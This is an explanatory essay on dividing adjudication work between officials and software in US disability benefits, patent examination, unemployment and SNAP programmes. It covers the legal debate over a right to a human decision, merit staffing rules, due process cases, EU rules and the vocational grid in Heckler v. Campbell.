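# Dividing Decisions Between People and Machines in Government Benefits and Intellectual Property Adjudication

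## How benefit claims and patent applications are decided

In administrative adjudication, a government agency rather than a court decides one person's or firm's case under existing law. An agency adjudicates when it awards a disability benefit, stops a welfare payment, registers a trademark or refuses a patent. *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021) contrasts adjudication with rulemaking, which is forward-looking and affects broad classes of unnamed people. The adjudicator is the official who decides the case, such as a claims examiner, patent examiner or administrative judge.

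US federal agencies adjudicate more cases than all the federal courts combined, according to *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020). The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays disability benefits, received more than 2.5 million disability claims in 2016. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) received 643,349 patent filings in 2018 and had 8,185 examiners. These caseloads lead agencies to look for work that a machine could do. What they can hand over depends on what the work involves, which is easiest to see by following a single case through each agency.

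### A disability claim

The legal definition of disability is narrow. A medically determinable impairment must prevent the claimant from doing any "substantial gainful activity" (roughly, paid work above a set level of earnings), and it must be likely to last at least twelve months or end in death.

Take a warehouse worker of 52 who has injured his spine and stopped work. SSA receives his application and sends it to an office of his state government, the Disability Determination Service. An examiner there collects his medical records and, with a medical or psychological consultant, works through five questions in order. They come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Evaluation of disability in general* (2025):

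1. Is he doing substantial gainful activity? If he is, the claim fails, whatever his medical condition.
2. Does he have a severe impairment, one that significantly limits his ability to do basic work and will last long enough? If not, the claim fails.
3. Does the impairment meet or equal an entry in the agency's list of impairments? If it does, he is disabled, and the examiner ignores his age, education and work experience.
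4. Can he still do the work he used to do? If he can, the claim fails.
5. Can he adjust to any other work, given his age, education and experience? If he can, the claim fails. If he cannot, he gets the benefit.

Between the third and fourth steps, the examiner assesses his "residual functional capacity", the most he can still do despite the injury, such as how much he can lift or how long he can stand. The last two steps depend on that assessment.

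Steps one, two and four can end a claim only in refusal, and step three only in an award. A claim still undecided after step four is awarded or refused at step five. The regulation lets an examiner who lacks evidence about the claimant's past jobs skip to step five. The examiner then needs to return to step four only if the claimant might be unable to adjust to other work or might fit one of two special profiles that lead to an award.

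The steps also call for different kinds of thinking. Step one is mostly a comparison of earnings with a threshold. Working out what a man with a bad back can lift means reading records from several doctors who may disagree. For mental impairments, the examiner rates the claimant in four areas, such as interacting with others and keeping up concentration, and the Code of Federal Regulations describes that assessment as "complex and highly individualized". At step five, the work may become mechanical again, because SSA has a table, the vocational grid, that turns a given combination of capacity, age, education and experience into an answer. The capacity entered into the table still depends on the examiner's earlier judgment.

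If the state office refuses him, the worker can appeal in four steps, according to the August 2026 text of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. He first asks for reconsideration, and a different examiner reviews the old evidence and anything he adds. Next he can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers the claim afresh. He can then ask SSA's Appeals Council to review the judge's decision, and finally he can sue in a federal district court. The process within the agency is "informal, non-adversarial", and the judge must develop the record fully rather than wait for the claimant to prove his case. A claimant who misses a deadline loses the right to go further unless he can show good cause.

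Some claimants have not had all of these levels, because the Social Security Administration ran a test in ten states that removed reconsideration for applications filed from October 1999. The test affected the agency's award figures until March 2020. Hearings are the slow and expensive part of the process. In fiscal 2025 the agency completed 395,000 hearings, had 281,000 pending, and took an average of 284 days to reach a decision. Its state offices completed 276 cases per year of staff time, while its hearing offices completed 83.

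### A patent application

For example, an engineer who has designed a new hinge for a folding bicycle applies for a patent by filing a written description, drawings and a set of claims. The claims are numbered sentences that define what she wants the right to exclude others from making. Engstrom and colleagues divide the process after filing into three stages.

The first is classification, in which the USPTO assigns the application one or more codes from a scheme of over 250,000 that it shares with the European Patent Office. The codes are arranged in a tree. For example, the section "Physics" contains the class "Measuring Instruments", which contains subclasses for measuring length, distance and volume. The codes determine which group of examiners gets the application, and so partly determine where they will look for earlier inventions. In 2020 an outside contractor assigned the codes, apparently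 using human experts and a model trained on those experts' coding decisions.

The examiner then searches for "prior art", meaning earlier patents, articles, products in public use and anything else that might show the hinge is not new. This search takes much of an examiner's time, and software now helps with it. In the period Engstrom and colleagues describe, an examiner had about 19 hours to handle an application from start to finish.

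Third, the examiner decides. The hinge must be new and must not have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. If the examiner rejects a claim, she must cite the prior art she relies on and explain the rejection clearly enough for the engineer to answer it. The engineer can then contest the rejection or narrow her claims, and this exchange may repeat several times. Examination ends when the examiner approves the application or the engineer abandons it. In 2018, the average wait for the first response alone was 15.8 months.

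If an examiner keeps rejecting an applicant's claims, the applicant can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, where administrative patent judges hear the case, and then to the federal courts. Since *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the head of the agency must have some power to review those judges' decisions.

Trademark applications follow much the same course. Staff code the design elements of the mark (a puma, for example, is coded as a large cat), and an examining attorney searches for earlier marks and decides whether the public would be likely to confuse them with the new one. The volume is similar, with 638,847 filings in 2018, but the office then had only 579 examining attorneys and issued a first response in 3.4 months on average.

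Benefits agencies and patent offices can both make wrongful denials and wrongful grants. A disability examiner who overlooks a doctor's note may deny a benefit that the claimant is legally entitled to. A patent examiner who misses an earlier hinge like the applicant's grants her a patent she is not entitled to.

### The tasks inside a decision

The two processes look unlike each other, but they break down into the same eight tasks.

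| Task | Disability claim | Patent application |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Record the claimant's details and work history | Log the application and assign its codes |
| Gathering evidence | Obtain medical records, order an examination | Search for prior art |
| Triage | Pick out claims for a fast track | Send the application to the right group of examiners |
| Finding facts | Establish what the claimant can still do | Establish what an earlier document disclosed |
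| Applying the rule | Read a result off the vocational grid | Check whether one earlier document contains every element of a claim |
| Exercising judgement | Weigh doctors who disagree | Ask whether a skilled person would have found the invention obvious |
| Writing reasons | Draft the decision | Draft the rejection and its citations |
| Checking quality | Look for errors in draft decisions | Review a sample of finished examinations |

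Triage means sorting cases to set their order or route, usually by apparent difficulty or likely outcome, though the patent office sorts mainly by subject. Judgement means weighing evidence or applying an open-ended standard, and an official exercises it even where the law allows only one right answer. Discretion is the legal freedom to choose between two or more lawful outcomes on the same facts. The examiner deciding whether the hinge was obvious exercises a great deal of judgement but, at least in principle, has no discretion.

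An agency can automate any one of the eight without automating the decision. SSA offers several examples from before 2020. It built a model that estimated which claimants waiting for a hearing were likely to win. Judges never saw the estimates, but the agency used them to move likelier winners up the queue so that disabled people would get their money as soon as possible. Another program, Insight, checks draft decisions for more than 30 kinds of possible mistakes, such as citing a regulation that does not exist or applying a row of the grid that does not match the claimant's age. SSA was also planning a tool that would find duplicate medical records in a file and suggest that staff remove them. These tools are decision support. Under full automation, an agency would issue a decision without any official looking at the individual case, and Engstrom and colleagues judged the tools they studied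 to be "a far cry" from that.

Still, automating a task around the decision affects the decision itself. A fast-track program for new disability claims screened them partly by the date the disability began. Engstrom and colleagues point out that neither the statute nor the regulations seem to mention this criterion, so a choice by the people who built the model affected who got an answer quickly. Automating evidence-gathering requires more care, because a program that misses one doctor's note can change the result of a claim while the official believes she has decided it herself.

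### The kinds of software

The term "artificial intelligence" covers systems that work in very different ways, and officials can inspect some far more easily than others. Four kinds are relevant to deciding benefit claims and patent applications.

The oldest type of system is a set of programmed rules. A programmer writes the legal rule as instructions, such as refusing a claim at step one if monthly earnings exceed the limit. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls these systems hand-coded and cites the platforms that Florida, Texas and California have used to determine eligibility for public benefits. When such platforms failed, it was usually because somebody had coded a rule wrongly or distorted the policy when translating it into code. Anyone who can read the program can in principle find the fault, but thousands of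 rules may interact, and a rule that looks neutral may not be neutral in effect. For example, a rule that refuses anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment could disadvantage women who had taken maternity leave.

Robotic process automation is simpler. A script reproduces a clerk's keystrokes and mouse clicks: it opens a claimant's record, copies the date of birth and pastes it into a second system that isn't connected to the first. Researchers often describe it in the language of AI, as Rystrøm and colleagues observe, though whether any rule-following software counts as AI is disputed.

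Predictive models get their rules from past cases instead of from a programmer. SSA's model for ranking hearing cases used a standard method, naïve Bayes, which is simple enough to set out. In outline, for a claimant of a given age with a given impairment, it computes

P(award | age, impairment) ∝ P(award) × P(age | award) × P(impairment | award)

and does the same for the other possible outcomes. The first term on the right is the share of all past claimants who won. The other two are the shares of those winners who were of that age and who had that impairment. The outcome with the largest product is the prediction. The method is "naïve" because it treats age and impairment as unrelated among people with the same outcome, although back trouble, for one, becomes commoner with age. SSA's version marked about 10% of cases as likely to end in a full award, and reviewers granted significantly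 fewer than that, which suggested to Engstrom and colleagues that the model needed recalibrating.

An expert can inspect a model like this one and see what each fact contributes. Rystrøm and colleagues call such models glass-box systems. In a black-box system, such as a large neural network, the learned rule is too complicated for even an expert to follow, so auditors have to test it by feeding it cases and checking its outputs. Agencies use black-box systems anyway because they often do better with images and free text.

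Language models are one kind of black box. A developer, usually an outside company, trains the model on an enormous quantity of general text to predict what comes next, and the model can then summarise a medical file, answer a question or draft a letter without separate training for each job. An agency needs little technical skill to use one, but it may also skip the testing. New York City launched a language-model chatbot to help business owners with local regulations, and it wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Adjudication poses a further difficulty because a language model will produce a fluent explanation on request, but, as Rystrøm and colleagues stress, nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the actual basis of the output. Developers have also begun to connect these models to other software so that they can carry out a series of steps on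 their own. Rystrøm and colleagues treat such systems as a separate, "agentic" class.

One product may mix several kinds. Many of Insight's flags, for example, use written rules first, then a small trained model where the rules find nothing.

### How much of a hearing the law requires

Agencies add software to a process that the law has already shaped, and the law requires much more formal procedure in some cases than in others. In *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication*, Asimow (2023) sorts federal adjudication into three types. He first proposed them in a 2016 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, and ACUS's *Evidentiary Hearings Not Required by the Administrative Procedure Act* (2016) opens with the same three.

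A statute places Type A cases under the formal hearing rules of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An administrative law judge presides, decides only on the evidence in the record, may not discuss the case privately with one side, and is independent of the staff who investigated it. Disability hearings at SSA make up the vast majority of Type A cases, and SSA employed 86% of the government's 1,931 administrative law judges in 2017.

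Type B also involves an evidentiary hearing, but something other than those formal rules requires it, such as another statute or the agency's own regulations. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the Board of Veterans' Appeals and the immigration courts all hold Type B hearings. These hearings are less formal on paper because the 1946 Act's protections do not apply to them. Asimow warns that many are in practice at least as formal as Type A hearings, especially since most Type A hearings are disability cases in which the judge does much of the inquiring.

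Type C covers all adjudication in which the agency doesn't have to give anyone an evidentiary hearing, and it may amount to 90% of federal adjudication. It includes both the approval of a new drug and a forest ranger's decision about who gets the last campsite. In The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Adopts Recommendations For Best Practices in Informal Adjudication* (2024), Asimow says an agency designing such a procedure has to balance the stakes, accurate fact-finding, wise use of discretion, available resources, cost, and whether the people involved will think the procedure fair.

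The warehouse worker's case is therefore Type A once it reaches a judge, and the engineer's appeal is Type B. The original examination of her patent application is harder to classify. Engstrom and colleagues call patent examination Type C because an examiner searches every available database and so never has a closed record. But Asimow also distinguishes the "frontline decision", which staff make on the papers, from the "primary decision", which comes after the private party has had the chance to present evidence and argument against it. On that view, an examiner's rejection looks like a frontline decision in a process that can end in a Type B hearing. The distinction between the two decisions probably matters more for automation than the type labels do. In Types A and B, a neutral official who had no part in the frontline decision makes the primary one, but in Type C the same official often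 makes both, so a machine's early mistake may never reach anyone new to the case.

### Due process

The statutes must comply with the Constitution, which forbids the government to take away life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Two Supreme Court decisions explain what this means for benefits.

Before *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City ended people's welfare payments after a written review and offered a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the hearing must come first, because an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting. The hearing need not be a full trial, but the recipient must get timely notice with reasons and be allowed to speak in person, question adverse witnesses, and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker must be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and state the reasons for the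 decision and the evidence behind it.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned a man whose disability benefits SSA had stopped without a prior hearing, and here the agency won. The Court held that the amount of process due depends on three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
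- the government's interest, including the money and effort that additional safeguards would cost.

The Court concluded that a hearing before disability payments stopped was not worth its cost. It reasoned that disability insurance does not depend on financial need, so wrongly stopping payments would usually do less harm than cutting off welfare. Eligibility was also mainly a medical question, and doctors' written reports could answer it more reliably than they could answer questions about a welfare recipient's honesty or circumstances. Claimants could still get a full hearing later, with back pay if they won.

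The minimum that due process requires thus depends on the circumstances. Harrington and Sheffner report that the Supreme Court has upheld benefit procedures with no opposing side. They add that a brief interview, like those given to visa applicants, typically satisfies the Constitution only where due process does not apply or applies with reduced force. Goldberg and Mathews both concerned people who were already receiving benefits, and neither case involved software. The requirements in Goldberg plainly presuppose a person who listens to the claimant. The second Mathews factor concerns error rates and what it would take to lower them, and some writers now use it to compare a human adjudicator with a machine.

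## The view that only officials should decide

In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court pictured a welfare recipient speaking to an official who would listen and then decide. Some lawyers want to make this a rule. They would let an agency use software to collect medical records, search for earlier patents, do the arithmetic and even draft the decision, but they would require an official to make the decision and answer for it.

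This view requires that a human being decide and that this person be a public employee whom politicians and contractors can't easily pressure. People often treat these two requirements as one. American law spells out the second in far more detail, and much of the confusion in current guidance comes from agencies trying to derive a rule about machines from a rule about staff.

### Why a person should decide

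*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, argues on constitutional grounds that due process has four core features in all but the most trivial or routine cases: a chance to explain one's case, a judgment by a human decision-maker, an explanation of that judgment, and an appeal. The chapter acknowledges that no court of last resort seems to have ruled on whether the decision-maker must be human, so it relies on past cases, which all involved humans confronting other humans. In *Goss v. Lopez*, for example, the Supreme Court required a school to tell a student the charges against him and, if he denied them, to explain the evidence and hear his side, even for a suspension of ten days or less. *Morgan v. United States* held that whoever hears a case must also decide it, which seems to forbid an arrangement in which officials gather the evidence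 and a machine rules on it.

The precedents alone can't settle the matter, because the judges who wrote them had no alternative to a human decision-maker to consider. Their silence about machines is therefore weak evidence either way, and the argument also needs a reason why a human should decide.

Responsibility is the most practical reason to leave decisions to officials. An administrative law judge who ignores a doctor's note can be identified, a court can review her decision, and, unlike a program, she can regret the mistake. The chapter cites a warning by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that companies could use robots with legal personality as "liability shields", so that blame falls on a machine that nobody can meaningfully punish. An agency could avoid blame in much the same way without giving a machine legal personality. If the official says the system decided, and the contractor says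 it built the system to the agency's specification, the claimant has nobody to hold to account.

Officials can also lose authority without anyone deciding that they should. In *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Administrative Conference of the United States warns that staff who rely reflexively on a tool may in effect hand their discretion to the person who designed it. SSA's fast-track model is a small example, since its test of when a disability began doesn't come from legislation. The Conference tells agencies to ensure that "appropriate officials have the knowledge and power to be accountable" for decisions that software makes or assists. It adds that an agency may want people to decide for reasons unrelated to accuracy, for example because the public would find a machine inhumane. But it doesn't endorse a general rule, and it accepts that some over-reliance on a system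 may be tolerable where the system has recently done significantly better than the alternatives.

Another argument is about equality between the judge and the judged. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, two legal scholars on whom the Cambridge chapter draws, say that judgment in a democracy must have "role-reversibility", meaning that whoever judges should be exposed to the same process and its effects. An examiner who refuses the warehouse worker's claim could injure her own back next year and apply to the same office. That may make her take the decision more seriously, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility would have value even if it made her no more accurate, because citizens would still be governing one another. Since their argument doesn't depend on accuracy, error rates can't refute it. But if officials are less accurate than machines, error rates can show how many more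 claimants would be wrongly refused, and those claimants might fairly ask what they received in return.

The chapter calls these rights "inalienable" because its author expects agencies to offer to buy them. For example, a state might offer disability recipients an extra $20 a month in exchange for letting it monitor their social media accounts and letting a machine-learning program end their benefits, without appeal, if the program finds them fit for work. The author rejects this bargain, which a libertarian might consider fair, for two reasons. It would destroy the entitlement itself, which includes the ability to make one's case to another person, and people in need are badly placed to refuse it. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) already prevents a government from creating a property entitlement while declaring that it carries no procedural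 rights, but the author fears that side deals could achieve the same result.

These arguments don't explain why the person should be a civil servant, so defenders add a political one. The Century Foundation's *Merit Staffing in State Employment Service and Unemployment Insurance Programs* starts from James Madison's remark that a government must first control the governed and then be obliged to control itself, and treats an impartial career staff as one means of self-control. A protected official can refuse a hint from the governor's office to cut the number of people receiving benefits before an election, whereas a program applies whatever settings its managers choose. However, a change to a program can leave a written record, which an informal request to an office manager usually doesn't, though the record helps only if someone outside the agency can find it.

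### Is there a right to a human decision?

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that these concerns do not establish a right that any individual could claim. He considers only decisions that governments make in large numbers and for which they have enough past data to predict well. This excludes most trials but includes welfare determinations.

Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and finds that none of them supports one: accuracy across the whole population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about that person, and harmful effects on society at large. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who largely agrees with Huq, summarizes the argument in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. Huq argues that machines often make fewer errors in total than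 people do, and that designers can correct a machine's bias more readily than a supervisor can correct an official's. He also points out that officials take many serious actions without giving reasons, such as when police stop people in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal.

On dignity, Huq replies that an official in a mass system may rank a claimant in a hurry and in public, and may simply dislike her. Some people would rather have a machine than a powerful stranger handle their private troubles. Huq argues that people take part in a "machine decision" too, since they choose the data and decide what the tool should predict, so in his view the dispute is about when people take part.

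Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce. In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so about 10% of the claimants it rates 10% likely to qualify do qualify. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equal treatment. But if an agency refuses everyone in that 10% group, about one refusal in ten is wrong even though the tool is well calibrated in the statistical sense. A right to good calibration doesn't help a wrongly refused applicant, who needs a person to look at her case.

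Huq's own introduction describes such a case. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person examined the result. Huq generally argues that flawed tools should be improved. A defender of human decisions can accept this and still argue that people in Taylor's position need a person to check the result until a better tool is available.

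Other scholars have challenged both sides. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the inference, made by many supporters of automation, that machines would do better because people decide badly. They argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines motives for the European version of the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on every one. He still wants the law to protect human agency, but by means other than putting a person at the end of an automated process.

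It seems to me fair to say that Huq has the better of the argument against a universal right.

 A legislature can still choose to reserve certain decisions to officials, however, and Congress did so long before anyone argued about algorithms.

### Merit staff and "inherently governmental" work

The Social Security Act of 1935 left unemployment insurance largely to the states and kept federal officials out of state hiring. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how reports soon came in of benefits arriving weeks late, and how critics blamed clerks who owed their jobs to party connections. In January 1939 President Roosevelt told Congress that "incompetent and politically dominated personnel" had done distinct harm in some states. Later that year Congress required states to maintain personnel standards "on a merit basis". This was a large demand, because as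 of 1936 only four states had required civil service appointments for this work. Public employees hired under these rules are called merit staff. Agencies select and promote them on ability, and the law protects them from partisan coercion.

The rule did not specify which jobs it covered, and states reasonably asked whether it extended to cafeteria workers. The answer came from Circular A-76, a federal contracting policy that the White House budget office first issued in 1966. The circular now divides government activities into commercial ones, which agencies should largely put out to competition, and "inherently governmental" ones, which their own employees must perform. It defines an inherently governmental activity as one "so intimately related to the public interest as to mandate performance by government personnel". These activities include decisions that significantly affect a private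 person's life, liberty or property. They normally involve substantial discretion, which counts only if it commits the government to one of several possible courses that existing policies have not already narrowed. Ho and colleagues quote a commentator who considered the term extremely hard to define.

Some benefit decisions seem to meet only half of the circular's definition of work reserved for civil servants. Stopping someone's unemployment pay affects their property, but if the law allows only one right answer on the facts, the official has no discretion in the circular's sense.

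Software makes the problem worse. The 1983 version of the circular classified automatic data processing, including programming and systems engineering, as commercial. Federal policy therefore reserved decisions for civil servants and steered programming to contractors, which was workable until agencies began using programs to make decisions.

### The Labor Department's letter of January 2021

During the pandemic Congress let states use temporary staff outside the merit system to process unemployment claims. As that permission neared its end, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 12-01, Change 2* (2021) told states which work they could go on giving to others. It reserved four functions to merit staff:

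1. advising a claimant about eligibility, or an employer about tax liability, in that person's specific circumstances;
2. analysing facts so as to actually make a determination of eligibility or liability;
3. making the determination;
4. directly supervising the people who do any of these things.

The department distinguishes between contractors who collect and pass on information and contractors who make decisions. A contractor may read a claimant the questions on a form and type in his answers. If the claimant asks what to put, given how he left his last job, the contractor must refer him to a merit-staffed employee. Contractors may also run data processing that requires no discretion and has no bearing on eligibility.

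On fraud, the department went further and explicitly ruled out automation: "Determinations of overpayments or fraud may not be made using automated systems". Ho and colleagues think this was probably a response to failures such as Michigan's, where a fraud-detection system accused nearly 40,000 people and was wrong about 93% of the time.

The rest of the list is about staffing models, so a state has to infer what it means for software. Ho and colleagues read the letter strictly, as prohibiting automated decisions and a good deal of decision support. On their reading, full automation would violate the third function, and a chatbot that told a claimant whether she qualified would violate the first. Even a tool that only analysed the facts for an adjudicator could violate the second.

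Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals shows why the second function matters. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that would read hearing transcripts and evidence, recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and supply its own analysis. At least one human referee would review the recommendation, then sign and issue it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise the document, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

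A person would sign every one of these rulings, so the plan appears to respect the third function, but it is much less clear that the referee would have analysed the facts. Disagreeing would also lead to an investigation, while she could agree just by signing. Whether reviewers in her position catch mistakes is an empirical question, but the plan raises a problem for the view itself. If the view requires only a signature, an agency can satisfy it in five minutes with very little benefit to the claimant, but requiring the official to weigh the evidence herself would remove most of Nevada's saving. An official can't honestly explain a conclusion she hasn't reached, so defenders who rely on responsibility and reasons need the stricter requirement.

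### Staging a food-benefit case

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food, has a narrower rule. The unemployment statute required merit personnel generally, though later guidance narrowed it. Congress's 1977 SNAP rule applies to the staff who carry out "certification". According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees the states' programs, certification includes interviewing applicants, determining eligibility and benefit levels, and making changes that may affect either. The agency defends the rule by citing systemic failures it has seen where states gave parts of the work to private contractors.

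According to a study that the agency commissioned, the regulation requires a merit worker to make the final decision on every case. Ho and colleagues point out that the words "final decision" don't appear in the regulation. Under the study's interpretation, robotic process automation may not authorise, deny or change benefits, but it may organise and edit information to "stage the case" for a worker.

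Georgia uses a bot in this way when households renew their benefits, as the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) explains. If a household has sent documents electronically for everything it reported, the bot:

- enters the information into the eligibility system;
- compares it with what the system already holds;
- flags any mismatch for a merit worker.

The worker then reviews the case and recertifies the household. New Mexico's "BabyBot" adds information from hospital staff to the case file. The savings are limited because a worker still has to review the bot's updates. In its summary of the commissioned study, the agency noted that staging doesn't reduce the number of tasks a worker receives, though each may take less time.

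The same 2025 memo lists bots that complete tasks without a worker. In Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico, software automatically processes households' periodic reports if they are complete and show no changes, and sends the rest to a worker. A Texas bot compares case files with death records. When it finds a perfect match for someone who lived alone, it updates the case, which triggers a notice of adverse action. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that a bot may only stage a case. The federal agency seems to tolerate full automation where no judgment is needed, although a false death record would be serious for the person concerned.

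States need only notify the agency of tools like these, but they need its approval in advance for machine learning and other AI. A state must explain how it will limit bias, how the tool will affect the duties of merit staff, and how it would audit the tool's individual actions if a claimant appealed.

The staffing rule is loosening. In March 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the merit standards, advised that states may choose their own staffing methods unless another statute or regulation requires a specific one. SNAP's statute does contain a merit requirement, and the USDA Food and Nutrition Service is still working out how that requirement fits with the advice. Its *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invites states to propose demonstration projects in which non-merit personnel certify households. The invitation does not mention machines. But if a contractor's employee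 may certify a household, a state can no longer object to software merely because it isn't a civil servant, and would have to explain why the decision needs a person.

### European law and rules for US federal agencies

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Huq notes that the article binds private bodies and some state ones. One of its exceptions allows EU or national law to authorise automated decisions with suitable safeguards, so a benefits agency may still automate its decisions fully if such a law authorises it.

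The word "solely" left an obvious loophole, which was to put a person at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed it in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores, which banks use to decide on loans. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a recommendation that benefits officials nearly always follow might count as the decision, whoever signs it. It remains unclear how much work the official must do to avoid that result. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticizes the regulation for offering no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review after the fact.

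The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems used in benefits decisions, but it doesn't require an official to make each decision. Annex III, point 5(a), classifies as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to over-reliance and overriding their output. EU legislators have postponed these duties until December 2027.

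US federal agencies have a weaker rule, in the budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. According to Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026), in *United States*, it treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to government programs. Where possible, agencies must give people affected by such a decision timely human review and a chance to appeal. A machine may therefore refuse a claim before any official looks at it. The Biden administration's earlier memorandum also required agencies to give people reasonable and timely notice of AI use, and Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman find no apparent equivalent in the new one. A claimant who gets no human review can't sue under M-25-21, because it provides no private means of enforcement.

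American courts have moved slightly toward a firmer rule. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a criminal case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that due process forbids treating a computed risk score as the determinative factor in whether an offender can safely remain in the community. Huq reads this as requiring a judge in the loop. The court also refused to make the state disclose more about how the score worked, so a judge may have to decide whether she disagrees with a score without knowing how it was calculated.

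### Late decisions or unlawful ones

The most damaging practical objection, made by Ho and colleagues, is that an agency can't obey all these rules at once. The Labor Department's letter reserves every determination to merit staff, yet the department accepted in its 2012 handbook that some states issue certain determinations automatically. Federal standards also require states to pay promptly. During the pandemic, claims rose to as much as 33 times their normal volume. One state estimated that it needed at least three times its staff, but staffing grew by only 42% between 2020 and 2021. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their money. States could decide late or risk deciding unlawfully, and many chose speed and experimented with AI.

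The conflict goes back to the statute's merit-staffing provision, which the Labor Department quotes in its letter. The provision requires states to use methods of administration "reasonably calculated to insure full payment" of benefits "when due", and lists merit standards among those methods. Congress adopted merit staffing partly to fix late payments, so an interpretation that makes payments later conflicts with the rule's purpose.

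Defenders can answer part of this. A department could rewrite contradictory guidance to clearly permit staging and forbid automated refusals. Much of the delay also came from old technology and small budgets, which better funding could address without letting a machine decide anything. But a state can't triple its trained workforce in a few weeks, and households with no income can't wait while it hires and trains people. A merit worker's signature also doesn't guarantee that a decision is lawful. According to Ho and colleagues, agencies made nearly half of their food-benefit denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice.

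The 2012 handbook allows automation only where the facts lead to a single conclusion and requires an adjudicator to decide everything else. Accepting this exception can reduce the backlog, but a defender who accepts it can no longer claim that an official must make every decision.

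## The view that machines should apply rules and people should exercise judgement

The Labor Department's exception for facts that lead to a single conclusion is a narrow form of a broader view about how agencies should divide decisions. On this view, a program should answer the questions that a rule settles, because it will apply the rule faster and more consistently than a person. An official should answer the questions that require weighing evidence or applying an open-ended standard. Most claims raise both kinds of question, so the program and the official would usually each decide part of the same case.

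SSA drew a line much like this in 1978, on paper, when it introduced the vocational grid.

### The grid and Carmen Campbell

The grid helps answer the last question in a disability claim, which is whether someone who can't go back to their old job could do other work. Under the statute, that work only has to exist in the national economy. It doesn't matter whether it exists near the claimant's home, whether there is a vacancy, or whether anyone would hire her. Before 1978, SSA usually called a vocational expert to testify about this at each hearing. The experts often relied on standard guides, but critics frequently complained that they treated similar claimants differently. The grid let judges look up the answer in a published table instead.

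The leading case on the grid is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid, applied for disability benefits in 1979 because of a back condition and high blood pressure. She was 52, like the warehouse worker. The administrative law judge agreed that she could no longer work as a maid and then used the grid, which required four inputs.

| Input | The judge's finding | What the finding involved |
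|---|---|---|
| Physical capacity | "Light work" | Choosing between two doctors' reports |
| Age | 52 | Looking up a date, unless she was close to the edge of a bracket |
| Education | Limited | Looking at her schooling, and at her English, which she read fairly well but had difficulty speaking and writing |
| Work experience | Unskilled | Classifying her past jobs |

Those findings matched Rule 202.10, under which enough jobs existed for a person like her, so she was not disabled. A program could apply the rule to the findings instantly. But if Campbell could have done only sedentary work, a different row of the grid would have entitled her to benefits.

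The whole claim therefore depended on whether she could do light work, which the regulations defined as lifting up to 20 pounds at a time and frequently lifting or carrying up to 10. One doctor had written, without explanation, that she "may return to light-duty work". Another had written that she could lift and carry no more than 10 pounds, and the judge rejected his report as "without basis". Campbell had no lawyer. She said several times at the hearing that she couldn't lift things, but the judge didn't ask her about it. He also didn't ask whether the first doctor's "light-duty work" meant the same as "light work" in the regulations.

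The Supreme Court declined to consider whether the judge had asked enough questions. It had taken the case because a federal appeals court had required SSA to identify specific jobs that Campbell could do, which would have made the grid nearly useless. The justices reversed that decision, and all nine accepted that the grid was valid.

Their main reason was that step five contains two questions. SSA must decide what each claimant can do on evidence presented at a hearing, because the answer depends on the person. The jobs that exist in the national economy are the same for everyone, so the agency can settle that question once, by regulation, as fairly as it could by calling an expert to every hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court had already allowed other agencies to settle general issues this way, even where a statute guaranteed a hearing. SSA had received about 2.3 million disability claims in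 fiscal 1981, more than 250,000 of which needed a hearing, and the Court saw no point in arguing about the same job market at each hearing.

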